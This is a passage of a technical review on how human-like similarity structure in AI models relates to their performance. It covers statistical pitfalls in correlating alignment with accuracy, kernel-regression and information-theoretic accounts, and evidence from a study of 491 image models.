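Adjusting for several factors can reverse a relation. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) predicted the alignment of 77 language models from their design and training, using a mixed-effects model with a term for each model family. The number of attention heads (units that relate the words of a text to one another) alone correlated with alignment at 0.52. After adjustment for the other features, models with more heads were slightly less aligned.

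An adjustment removes too little if the researcher measures the third factor badly. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, prove that when a confounder produces the whole correlation between two other quantities, the correlation left after adjustment grows steadily as the measurement of the confounder becomes less reliable. In the example above, if only half the variance in the recorded sizes reflected true size, the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0.02. A larger sample would only make this spurious correlation more statistically significant.

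A model's number of parameters is often known exactly, but it may be a poor stand-in for what matters, such as the variety of the training data. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that dividing a continuous factor into a few categories also leaves some of its effect uncontrolled. If a researcher recorded only whether each model was above or below the median size, the partial correlation in the example would be about 0.27 (assuming normally distributed sizes).

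Adjusting for a third factor removes part of the effect being measured if that factor lies on the causal path from alignment to performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjust for ImageNet accuracy because it might affect both alignment and few-shot learning. But human-like representations might improve ImageNet accuracy, and whatever produces that accuracy might then help a model learn new categories. Zoh and colleagues point out that a confounder and a factor on the causal path can produce the same correlations, so researchers need an experiment or other knowledge, such as the order of events in training, to tell them apart.

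Adjusting for a variable that alignment and performance both affect can make the two appear correlated when they are not. For example, people might download a model because its answers seem human-like or because it scores well on tests. If alignment and performance were unrelated and each correlated at 0.5 with downloads, adjusting for downloads would give a partial correlation of −0.33. Studying only popular models can cause a similar bias.

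### U-shaped relations

Pearson and Spearman correlations can miss a relation that changes direction. Suppose five agents have alignment scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and accuracies of 90%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 90%. Alignment predicts accuracy perfectly here, but both correlations are zero because accuracy falls as alignment increases to 0.5, then rises symmetrically.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths expected a U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance. To test for it, they subtracted the average alignment score from each model's score, divided by the standard deviation and squared the result. The squared score is large for models with unusually high or low alignment and small for those near the average. The squared score has a correlation of 1 with accuracy in the five-agent example, and it had significant positive correlations with few-shot performance for the 491 image models.

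A positive correlation with the squared score doesn't establish a U, because it can also occur when performance never falls as alignment rises. If the five accuracies were 50%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 90%, for example, the correlation would still be 0.54. The method also assumes that the bottom of the U is at the average alignment of the models in the sample. A regression that includes both alignment and its square avoids that assumption, but it can also suggest a U where there is none. In this example, its fitted curve would turn upwards at an alignment of 0.32, with models on both sides of that point. A more convincing test is to fit a separate line on each side of a turning point chosen in advance and show that the left line slopes down and the right line slopes up.

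Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that very poorly aligned models learned better than moderately aligned ones, but this finding comes from comparing only 15 of the 491 models: the five most aligned, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. Models of the same design also tended to cluster. For example, all the BEiT models, a family of image networks, had very low alignment and high few-shot performance. If a few such families make up most of the left side of the U, where alignment is low, the evidence for that side comes from a few designs rather than from many independent models. Repeating the test without each family in turn would show how much the result depends on any one of them.

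### Ceilings and narrow ranges

A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy that many agents get close to the highest possible score. Suppose five agents' true ability follows their alignment exactly, but on an easy test the worst gets 80% and the other four get 100%. The Spearman correlation between alignment and test score is then 0.71 instead of 1, because the test cannot separate the top four. A task that is too hard causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

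Plentiful feedback can also cause a ceiling effect. With enough corrections, nearly all the candy robots will end up behaving well, so alignment scores may correlate only weakly with performance at the end of training even if alignment greatly affects how fast the robots learn.

A narrow range of alignment scores also weakens a correlation. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is even, a correlation of 0.60 across a broad set of agents falls to about 0.35 in a subset whose scores are half as spread out. The outcomes need to vary as well. Ding and colleagues found much weaker correlations for antonyms and numbers than for sentences that defeat a common shortcut, where accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They suggest one possible reason is that accuracies varied less for antonyms and numbers.

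A wide range of scores can make a correlation look more useful than it is. When Holmström and colleagues left out OPT, whose models had seen little text in other languages, the correlation for ANC fell from 0.84 to 0.64. Similarly, if a simulation includes agents whose similarity matrices range from a perfect copy of the user's to a completely scrambled version, its correlation may be a poor guide for a developer choosing among models that all score between 0.4 and 0.5.

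### Noise in the two measures

Alignment and performance scores both contain measurement error, which usually pulls their correlation towards zero. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation across agents that reflects real differences between them. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the expected correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for alignment and 0.5 for a single run of the task, the expected correlation is about 0.38.

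Averaging repeated runs makes the performance measure more reliable. If one run has a reliability of ρ, the average of K runs has a reliability of Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Averaging 100 runs would raise the reliability of performance from 0.5 to 0.99 and the expected correlation from 0.38 to 0.53. To get closer to 0.60, the researcher would need a more reliable alignment score, for instance from more human ratings.

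Researchers can also divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the estimated reliabilities, a correction Spearman proposed in 1904. This is risky if a reliability is low or poorly estimated. For example, an observed correlation of 0.38 with estimated reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 gives a corrected value of 1.34, which is impossible for a correlation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the correction to two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network, separately for each of 100 image classes. The result was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities in place of the estimates.

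Errors can also inflate a correlation. Li and Ni found that when the two difficulty measures came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. Similarly, if a study of network designs trains each design only once, a lucky run might raise both the alignment and the performance of one design. Measuring alignment in one run and performance in another avoids this. If the claim is about individual finished models, however, the effects of a lucky run are a real property of the model, and separate runs are unnecessary.

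### Many tests and the best layer

With three alignment measures, five tasks and 12 layers, a researcher can calculate 180 correlations. If none of the relations were real, about nine would be significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with a limit of 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the largest p-value that falls within its limit and all smaller ones. Holmström and colleagues ran 20 tests, covering four measures on five tasks, so their lowest limit was 0.0025. After this correction, ILO and ANC were significant on all five tasks, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) on none.

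No correction can account for tests that a researcher leaves out. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model, giving captions to the language models and the matching pictures to the vision model. It then correlated the similarity scores with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.26 with one collection of captioned pictures, 0.46 with another and 0.66 with a third. With the third collection, the correlation was 0.73 for a set of science questions and not significant for a set of mathematics problems. A study that used only one of these combinations could have reached a different conclusion.

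The correlation of 0.66 was significant and the correlation of 0.26 was not, but this does not show that the two differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry list inferring a difference in this way as a common mistake. If the two correlations came from separate sets of 21 models, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.11. They came from the same models, so the better test is to resample the models and recalculate the difference each time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses this method to compare two predictors.

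Choosing a layer after seeing the results is a form of multiple testing. Suppose that alignment has no relation to performance in any of 12 layers and that the layers' errors are independent. With 20 agents, the chance that at least one layer gives a significant correlation is 46%, and the highest of the 12 correlations will average about 0.37. Real layers are not independent, so the actual figures are likely to be lower. To correct for the choice, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the performance scores among the agents, recalculate all 12 correlations and record the highest. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the highest correlation is at least as high as the highest in the original data.

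A spurious correlation can still arise if researchers instead take each model's highest alignment score over all its layers, without looking at performance. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, so their highest scores are more inflated, and they also tend to perform better. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measured this effect in comparisons between language and vision models. The correlation between CKA similarity and the language models' capability was 0.86 with raw scores and 0.45 after calibration for width and for the search over layers. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

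### What a study should report

To interpret a correlation between alignment and performance, a reader needs to know:

- how many agents there were, how many runs each had, and which of these the test counted as observations;
- how many families the agents came from, and whether the correlation also holds within families;
- which reference, items, similarity measure and layer produced the alignment scores, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the performance results;
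- how much training or feedback the agents received, and how many scored close to the top or bottom of the scale;
- how the researchers selected the agents, and how widely alignment and performance varied among them;
- the type of correlation and its confidence interval, with a plot that has one point per agent and marks the families;
- the correlation before and after any adjustment, and the reason for treating each third factor as a confounder;
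- the reliability of both measures, with the uncorrected correlation next to any corrected one;
- every combination of measure, layer and task that the researchers tried, including those that showed nothing.

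## How similarity structure shapes learning, and what it leaves open

A correlation can show that better-aligned agents tend to perform better, but not why. For learners that predict from similarities alone, algebra shows exactly how a wrong similarity leads to a wrong prediction. Neural networks are harder to analyse because later layers can compensate for how earlier ones change the similarities.

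### Predicting from similarities

Suppose a learner knows the values of a few training items and has to predict the value of a new item, x. In kernel regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities:

prediction = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x).

Here k is the kernel, which gives the similarity between any two items, and each training item has one weight, α. The learner chooses the weights so that the formula returns the known value of every training item. With a single training item whose similarity to itself is 1, the weight equals that item's value, and the formula reduces to the candy robot's rule of multiplying the penalty by the similarity.

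Kernel regression starts as ordinary linear regression on the items' vectors. A standard theorem shows that the best coefficients are a weighted sum of the training items' vectors, so the prediction depends only on dot products between items, and the learner never needs the vectors themselves. Wynn and colleagues use this to give an agent any representation they choose, as a table of similarities between items.

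Gaussian process regression makes the same prediction but starts from different assumptions. The learner treats every item's value as uncertain and assumes that similar items tend to differ from its expectations in the same direction. The kernel is now a covariance, which measures how strongly two uncertain values vary together. If stealing candy turns out worse than expected, the learner lowers its expectations for taking a wallet too. It also tracks its remaining uncertainty about each item, which helps an agent decide what to try next. When feedback is noisy, both methods add a constant to each training item's similarity to itself, so that no single piece of feedback has too much influence.

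### A student with the wrong similarities

Wynn and colleagues compare a teacher and a student who follow this rule and have the same feedback but different kernels. In their simplest case there are two training items with values y₀ and y₁. Each has variance s², which is its similarity to itself. The training items have similarity c_p to each other, and the new item has similarity c_g to both of them. The weights must satisfy

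α₀s² + α₁c_p = y₀ and α₀c_p + α₁s² = y₁.

Adding the two equations gives (α₀ + α₁)(s² + c_p) = y₀ + y₁. Since the prediction is c_g(α₀ + α₁),

prediction = c_g(y₀ + y₁)/(s² + c_p).

Suppose two acts have moral scores of 80 and 60, and s² is 1. (Multiplying every similarity, including s², by the same number would not change the prediction.) Each student below misjudges one similarity by 0.3.

| Learner | c_g | c_p | Prediction | Gap from teacher |
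|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56 | – |
| Student who underrates the similarity to the new act | 0.3 | 0.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Student who underrates the similarity between the training acts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70 | 14 |

The similarity between the training acts determines how much the second score adds to the first. If the two acts were identical, the prediction would be c_g times their average score, and if they were unrelated, it would be c_g times the sum. The student with c_p = 0.2 treats overlapping evidence as almost independent, so its prediction is too high and it is overconfident. Its remaining variance about the new act is 40% of the initial variance, compared with 52% for the teacher and 88% for the student with c_g = 0.3.

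The derivation measures the gap from the teacher's prediction, which may be wrong. If the new act's true score were 30, the student who predicted 28 would be off by 2 and the teacher by 26. The derivation therefore shows that misaligned students learn something different from what the teacher would have learned, but not that they learn less about the world.

The formula also assumes that the learner expects a value of 0 before any feedback. If the learner expected 50 instead, the three predictions would be 66, 58 and 70. The gaps would shrink to 8 and 4, but the larger would still be twice the smaller.

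The assumption that the new item is equally similar to both training items matters more. Suppose that one training act earned 10 points and the other lost 10. The formula then gives 0 for every student, however misaligned. In reality, the learner has to work out which of the two the new act resembles more. If the new act's similarity is c₀ to the act that earned points and c₁ to the one that lost them, the prediction is 10(c₀ − c₁)/(1 − c_p). For c₀ = 0.6, c₁ = 0.3 and c_p = 0.5 this is 6, and a student who swaps c₀ and c₁ predicts −6. This kind of mistake changes what the robot decides to do, and it cannot occur in the simplified case.

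From these formulas, Wynn and colleagues conclude that misjudging similarities between training and new items does more harm than misjudging similarities among the training items. This is true for two training items with non-negative similarities, but not in general. They extend the argument to n training items, but their printed formula does not reduce to the two-item one when n is 2. Repeating the steps above for n items, with s² = 1, gives a prediction of c_g times the sum of the values, divided by 1 + (n − 1)c_p. With 25 training acts that average 70 and the teacher's similarities from the table, the teacher predicts 81. Lowering c_g by 0.1 changes this prediction by 13, while lowering c_p by 0.1 changes it by 18. In their experiment with human moral judgements, however, the results matched their conclusion. The agents' rewards on new acts correlated at 0.77 with alignment on the training-to-new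 similarities and at 0.50 with alignment on the similarities among the training acts.

If the entries of the two tables have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, the alignment score also gives the typical error in a single similarity. At a correlation of ρ, matching entries typically differ by σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This difference is zero at ρ = 1, 0.45σ at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, so it grows fastest when alignment first drops below perfect. The calculation treats the entries as independent draws, which they are not.

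It also ignores differences in scale, which do not affect a correlation. A student who halves the teacher's similarity for every pair of different acts has perfect alignment by any correlation, yet predicts 34 instead of 56. This may matter little if the student only has to choose between new acts, because in the simplified case the student would still rank them in the same order as the teacher.

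### Kernel-target fit

Whether it helps to share the teacher's similarities depends on how well they suit the task. Kernel-target fit measures how closely a kernel's similarities match those in the quantity to be learned:

fit = ΣKᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × Σ(yᵢyⱼ)²).

Here yᵢ is item i's value minus the average value, and the sums run over all entries of the table. The researcher also centres the kernel table K by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding the average of the whole table. The product yᵢyⱼ is positive when items i and j are both above average or both below it. The formula is centered kernel alignment (CKA) with these products in place of the second system's similarities, and the fit lies between 0 and 1.

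Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) show in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* that the centring is essential. In their example, a straight line perfectly separates two groups of points. The centred fit is 1 whatever the sizes of the groups, but an older, uncentred version gives 0.71 when the groups are equal and 0.91 when one has 90% of the points. Cortes and colleagues also compared several kernels on each of five standard datasets. The centred fit correlated with the kernels' accuracy at between 0.94 and 0.998, but on one dataset, of DNA sequences, the uncentred version correlated with accuracy at −0.45.

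The four acts from the candy example show how the fit between a learner's similarities and the task can matter more than alignment. One learner has the same similarities as the person. A second learner has the person's similarity table with taking a wallet and buying candy swapped, so it groups acts by object. It rates the similarity of stealing and buying candy at 0.8, and of taking and returning a wallet at 0.6. The Spearman correlation between its similarities and the person's is 0.43. Each learner is told the scores of stealing candy and returning a wallet and has to predict the other two. In one task, dishonest acts score −1 and honest acts score 1. In the other, acts with a wallet score −1 and acts with candy score 1.

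| Task | New act | True score | Learner with the person's similarities | Learner that groups by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Taking a wallet | −1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Honesty | Buying candy | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Object | Taking a wallet | −1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Object | Buying candy | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The person's similarities have a fit of 0.95 for honesty and 0.27 for objects, and the other learner's fits are the reverse. A perfectly human-aligned learner therefore gets both new acts wrong in the object task. Any person could do this task easily, because people can attend to whichever feature matters, but a learner with a fixed kernel cannot. Wynn and colleagues found something similar in a control experiment, in which agents rewarded for choosing acts with long descriptions learned better from length-based similarities than from human ones.

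Alignment with people limits how much an agent's fit can differ from theirs. CKA and kernel-target fit are both cosines of angles between tables, so the angle between the agent's table and the target must lie between the difference and the sum of the angles that the human table makes with each of them. If the human table has a fit of 0.95 and the agent's CKA with it is 0.9, the agent's fit must be between 0.72 and 0.99. If the human fit is only 0.6, the same CKA allows anything from 0.19 to 0.89. When human similarity is only a moderate guide to the task, even a high alignment score is therefore a weak predictor of performance.

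Two tasks with the same fit can still have different learning curves. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, separate a kernel into independent patterns across the items, each with its own strength. A kernel learner needs fewer examples to learn the stronger patterns, but the fit depends only on the average strength of the patterns that make up the target. Suppose the strengths are 3, 2 and 1. A target made only of the middle pattern has the same fit as one that is half the strongest pattern and half the weakest. With few examples, the learner should do better on the mixed target, because it has already learned the strong half. With more examples, it should do better on the other target, because the weak half of the mixed target takes longest to learn. Canatar and colleagues therefore track how much of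 the target lies in the strongest pattern, in the strongest two, and so on.

### What similar representations guarantee

Researchers often compute alignment without any particular task in mind. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA then measures how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree on random tasks. Each task gives every item a random target value. A readout is a weighted sum of a network's units, fitted to the targets with a penalty on large weights. To measure agreement, they multiply the two readouts' outputs for each item and add up the products. The average of this sum over many random sets of targets, normalised so that a network compared with itself scores 1, is exactly CKA.

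If the penalty applies to large outputs instead of large weights, the same procedure gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). When large weights aren't penalized, a readout can use them to amplify a faint signal, which helps explain why basic CCA ignores stretching.

Human values differ from these random targets, under which stealing a wallet and stealing a purse would get independent scores. Harvey and colleagues provide a version of the formula for targets that are correlated across items, and another that finds the tasks on which two networks agree most and least. A researcher studying moral judgement could use the first version with correlations from human ratings.

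CKA also describes readouts that have a target for every item. The learner with the person's similarities and the learner that groups by object have a CKA of 0.51. If both receive all four honesty scores, their readout outputs are proportional to the following numbers.

| Act | Honesty score | Person's similarities | Grouping by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing candy | −1 | −1.60 | −0.35 |
| Taking a wallet | −1 | −1.45 | −0.50 |
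| Buying candy | 1 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Returning a wallet | 1 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

Both readouts now separate honest acts from dishonest ones, though the signal is weaker in the learner that groups by object. When the same learners had only two scores, they made opposite predictions about the other acts. Readouts can therefore agree when fitted to every target but disagree when fitted to only a few.

Procrustes distance gives a stricter guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, their readouts must also be close on average. The reverse holds only if the two similarity tables differ in few dimensions. For example, if the average squared gap between readouts is 0.02, the Procrustes distance can be at most 0.45 when the difference covers two dimensions, but up to 1 when it covers 50, out of a maximum possible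 distance of 1.41.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* about stitching, which feeds the internal activity of one network through a linear map into the later layers of another. Let R be the second network's average squared error, let A be the part of its representation that no linear map can recover from the first network, and let κ be the most by which its later layers can magnify a change in their input. The stitched network's error is at most (√R + κ√A)². With R = 0.04, κ = 2 and A = 0.01, the bound is 0.16, four times the original error. This is only an upper limit, and networks that stitch together well may still have quite different kernels. The theorem also assumes the best possible linear map and unlimited training data.

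*Usable information* is how much a representation improves the predictions of a given kind of decoder, such as a linear one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses it to define two kinds of similarity. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if the decoder can reconstruct each from the other. Under some technical conditions, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Functional similarity on a task doesn't imply representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the task and discard different details that the task doesn't need.

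To test this, Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network would keep more than 95% of the original accuracy. But many pairs with low representational similarity also stitched well. When they replaced 100 fine image categories with 20 broad ones, functional similarity rose for almost all pairs. A match on a detailed task should therefore carry over to a coarser version, but not the other way round. All the networks were trained on labelled images, none were transformers, and each comparison was between networks of the same general type.

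These guarantees depend on which transformations the reader can apply to the vectors. The two learners in the candy example have different similarity tables, but an invertible linear map turns either one's vectors for the four acts into the other's. They are therefore identical to a reader that can apply any linear map, even though they make opposite predictions from two examples. If the reader can only rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale the vectors, a perfect match means that the tables are proportional. Two kernel learners with proportional tables make the same predictions from any noise-free feedback, so only this stricter match guarantees that they learn alike from a few examples.

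### The same function with different similarities

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) ask how much can be inferred about a network's similarity matrix from the function the network computes. They study linear networks with two layers of weights. The first layer, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x, and the second layer, W₂, turns this into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the similarities between hidden vectors.

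Suppose a network classifies acts by whether they are thefts and whether they involve candy, with one hidden unit for each feature. Stealing candy has the hidden vector (1, 1), taking a wallet (1, 0) and buying candy (0, 1), so stealing candy has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of the other two acts. If we multiply the theft unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but stealing candy now has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to taking a wallet and 0.10 to buying candy.

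Braun and colleagues derive all the weights that solve a given training task as well as possible. Across these solutions, the hidden layer can have almost any similarity matrix, as long as it keeps the information the task needs. In one example, the hidden vectors of a network that had learned a hierarchy of categories form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they also rearranged the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer to any training image.

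Braun and colleagues prove that solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have nearly arbitrary similarity matrices, and so can the solutions least affected by noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights, however, does restrict the similarity matrix. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with the sum of all squared hidden activities and all squared weights in the second layer. In the theft and candy network, this sum is 6 before the change and 203 after it. The solutions that minimise the sum all share one similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely. In tests with digit-recognition networks, versions with needlessly rescaled or added hidden units also lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy, although they computed exactly the same function without noise.

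This could explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. Common training methods tend to favour small weights, and Braun and colleagues suggest that this selects solutions shaped by the task. But the resulting similarity matrix suits the network's training task, so it will resemble the human one only if that task groups items roughly as people do. The matrix also depends on the form of the preference for small weights. Minimising the squared weights of both layers also gives a unique similarity matrix, but usually a different one.

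Conversely, networks that do different things can have similar representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learned two features of their inputs, one easy and one hard. The networks classified both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Representational similarity analysis therefore scored these networks as very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. CKA also changes little when a direction with small variance is lost. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem still holds because it concerns perfect matches, but two representations may score just below 1 even when one lacks information that a task requires.

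### What each result holds fixed

These results seem to conflict because the analyses hold different things fixed. Some show that similarities determine what an agent learns, and others show that similarities are nearly irrelevant to what it does.

| Result | Held fixed | Free to change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynn and colleagues | Learning rule and feedback | Similarity table | A change in similarities changes predictions for new items |
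| Harvey and colleagues | Type of readout and its penalty, with a target for every item | Task | CKA is the average agreement between readouts |
| Almudévar and Ortega | What the reader can do | Task | A perfect match means equal usefulness for every task |
| Braun and colleagues, without noise in the weights | Function | Weights of both layers | Almost any similarity matrix is possible |
| Braun and colleagues, with noise in the weights | Function and the least possible sensitivity to noise | Rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors | Only one similarity matrix is possible |

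The theft and candy network shows how the first and fourth rows fit together. Suppose we freeze its hidden layer and train a new readout on a single example, a penalty of 10 for stealing candy. In the original network, kernel regression with dot products as similarities predicts a penalty of 5 for taking a wallet and 5 for buying candy. With the theft unit enlarged, it predicts 9.9 for taking a wallet and 0.1 for buying candy. Enlarging the candy unit instead would swap these two predictions. All three networks perform the original task equally well, but they generalize very differently from the same new example.

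An alignment score should therefore be most informative about how an agent learns something new from a few examples while its representations stay fixed, provided that human similarity fits the new task. Even then, performance may not rise steadily with alignment. By the student-teacher argument, performance should decline as alignment falls, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths derive a U-shaped relation from different assumptions. Alignment should be much less predictive of how well a network performs a task it has already mastered, because its later layers have had time to adapt to the similarities its earlier layers produce. If a network continues to adjust all its layers while it learns, its similarities change too, so a score taken beforehand describes only the initial ones.

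## Evidence from image and language models on task performance

The students in the previous section treat their own similarity judgments as correct, so they learn less from the teacher as those judgments diverge from the teacher's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead assume a student that can correct for its own errors. Under this assumption, learning falls at first and then rises as the judgments diverge further, giving a U-shaped curve.

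### Learning through a noisy channel

In the model, a teacher and a student know the same n objects, but each has its own representation of them. Only the teacher sees a new object. The teacher answers questions of the form "is it closer to B or to C?", and each answer rules out part of the student's space where the object could be. If the two agree on every such comparison, the student needs on the order of d log n answers to place the object among the others, where d is the number of dimensions.

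The same reasoning applies to labelled pictures, because a label implies a set of triplets. Labelling a picture "dog" implies that it is closer to pictures of other dogs than to pictures of cats. Learning a new category then means finding its centre or boundaries, and a student who needs fewer triplet answers also needs fewer labelled pictures.

Now suppose that the student disagrees with the teacher on a share e of all triplets, so that triplet agreement is 1 − e. The teacher's answers then reach the student as if over a line that flips each one with probability e. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, in bits per answer:

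C(e) = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the uncertainty that remains after each answer. A misaligned student needs at least 1/C(e) times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one.

| Share flipped, e | Triplet agreement | Capacity | Answers needed, relative to e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.029 | 34 |
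| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.531 | 1.9 |

If 50 answers are enough for a perfectly aligned student, a student with 90% agreement needs about 94 and one with 70% agreement needs about 421. Near 50% agreement, halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. At 50%, an answer is as likely to be wrong as right, so it carries no information. Learning becomes easier again below 50%, because a student who knows that nine in ten answers arrive reversed can reverse them all, leaving an error rate of 10%. The theorem therefore implies that, of two students, the one whose e is further from 0.5 in either direction needs fewer answers.

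The left side of this U depends on the student knowing that most answers are reversed. The student could find this out by comparing how it and the teacher represent familiar objects, but ordinary few-shot methods don't include that step. A classifier given one labelled picture of a dog will label nearby pictures in its representation space as dogs. If that space places dogs far from one another, the classifier will get most of them wrong, much as the learner that grouped acts by object got both new acts wrong in the honesty task.

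The model also assumes that the flips are random and independent, whereas real misalignment is systematic. Suppose a fifth of all triplets depend on distinctions a student cannot make, such as between dogs and wolves, and the student guesses on those and gets the rest right. Its overall e is 0.1, so the model predicts that it needs 1.9 times as many answers as a student with an e of 0. But it needs no extra answers for a task that depends only on the other distinctions, and no number of answers will teach it to tell dogs from wolves.

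Finally, 1/C(e) is a minimum, and reaching it requires an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many answers. A person who labels a handful of pictures does not use such a code.

### The test on 491 image models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths presented their test of the theory in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They compared 491 models with over 425,000 similarity judgements that 1,200 people had made about six sets of photographs. They gave each model a Pearson, a Spearman and a triplet score, each averaged over the six sets.

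The few-shot task used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a new classifier on activations from the model's last layer before the output, using 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 pictures per category. They tested the classifier on the remaining pictures. Alignment should matter most in this setup, because the representations are fixed and the classifier learns from only a few examples.

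Alignment correlated weakly with few-shot accuracy after adjustment for ImageNet accuracy, though most of the correlations were significant. Among the three groups of five models, the most aligned group learned best, the least aligned came second and the group nearest the average alignment came last.

The order was the same on three harder tests that involve no new learning. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, statues and other renditions of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average percentage of pictures each group classified correctly at the first guess.

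| Test | Score used to form the groups | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Triplet | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Triplet | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Triplet | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

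These gaps are large, but they come from 15 models and the averages are not adjusted for ImageNet accuracy. Across all 491 models, the squared alignment scores (which measure distance from the average in either direction) had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on the same tests, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variance.

The result was stronger for few-shot learning. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. For comparison, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 with one-shot learning of natural pictures (46% of the variance) and 0.81 to 0.86 with the three harder tests. ImageNet accuracy also had a weak U-shaped relation with alignment, so the groups with the highest and lowest alignment may have done better than the middle group partly because they contained better models in general.

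The relation weakened as the pictures became less like those in the human ratings. It was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and weaker still for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, though it remained significant for both. Kernel-target fit is one possible explanation, because people's judgments of how alike two animals look don't help identify a handwritten 7. But ImageNet accuracy also lost nearly all its predictive value on these tasks, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.07, so some of the weakening may have little to do with human similarity judgments.

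### Two different U-shapes

In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% triplet agreement, while in the analysis using squared scores it is at the average model. The two points coincide only if the average model agrees with people at the chance rate of 50%. The paper's main text does not give the range of triplet agreement among the 491 models. An appendix mentions models with "alignment near 0.5" but does not name the measure, so 0.5 could mean chance-level triplet agreement or a substantial correlation.

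Probably few of the models scored below 50%. Triplet and Spearman scores correlated at 0.992 across the models, and a triplet score below 50% normally goes with a negative Spearman score. A model with a negative Spearman score would tend to give its highest similarity ratings to the things that people find most different. Peterson and colleagues had already found clear positive correlations with human judgements for five image networks on the same six sets of photographs.

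If every model's agreement was above 50%, the channel theory predicts that performance rises steadily with alignment. If the low, middle and high groups had agreements of 55%, 65% and 75%, for example, they would need 138, 15 and 5 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student. The least aligned group should then have been by far the worst, but it came second. The right arm of the observed U would therefore fit the theory, while the left arm would contradict it.

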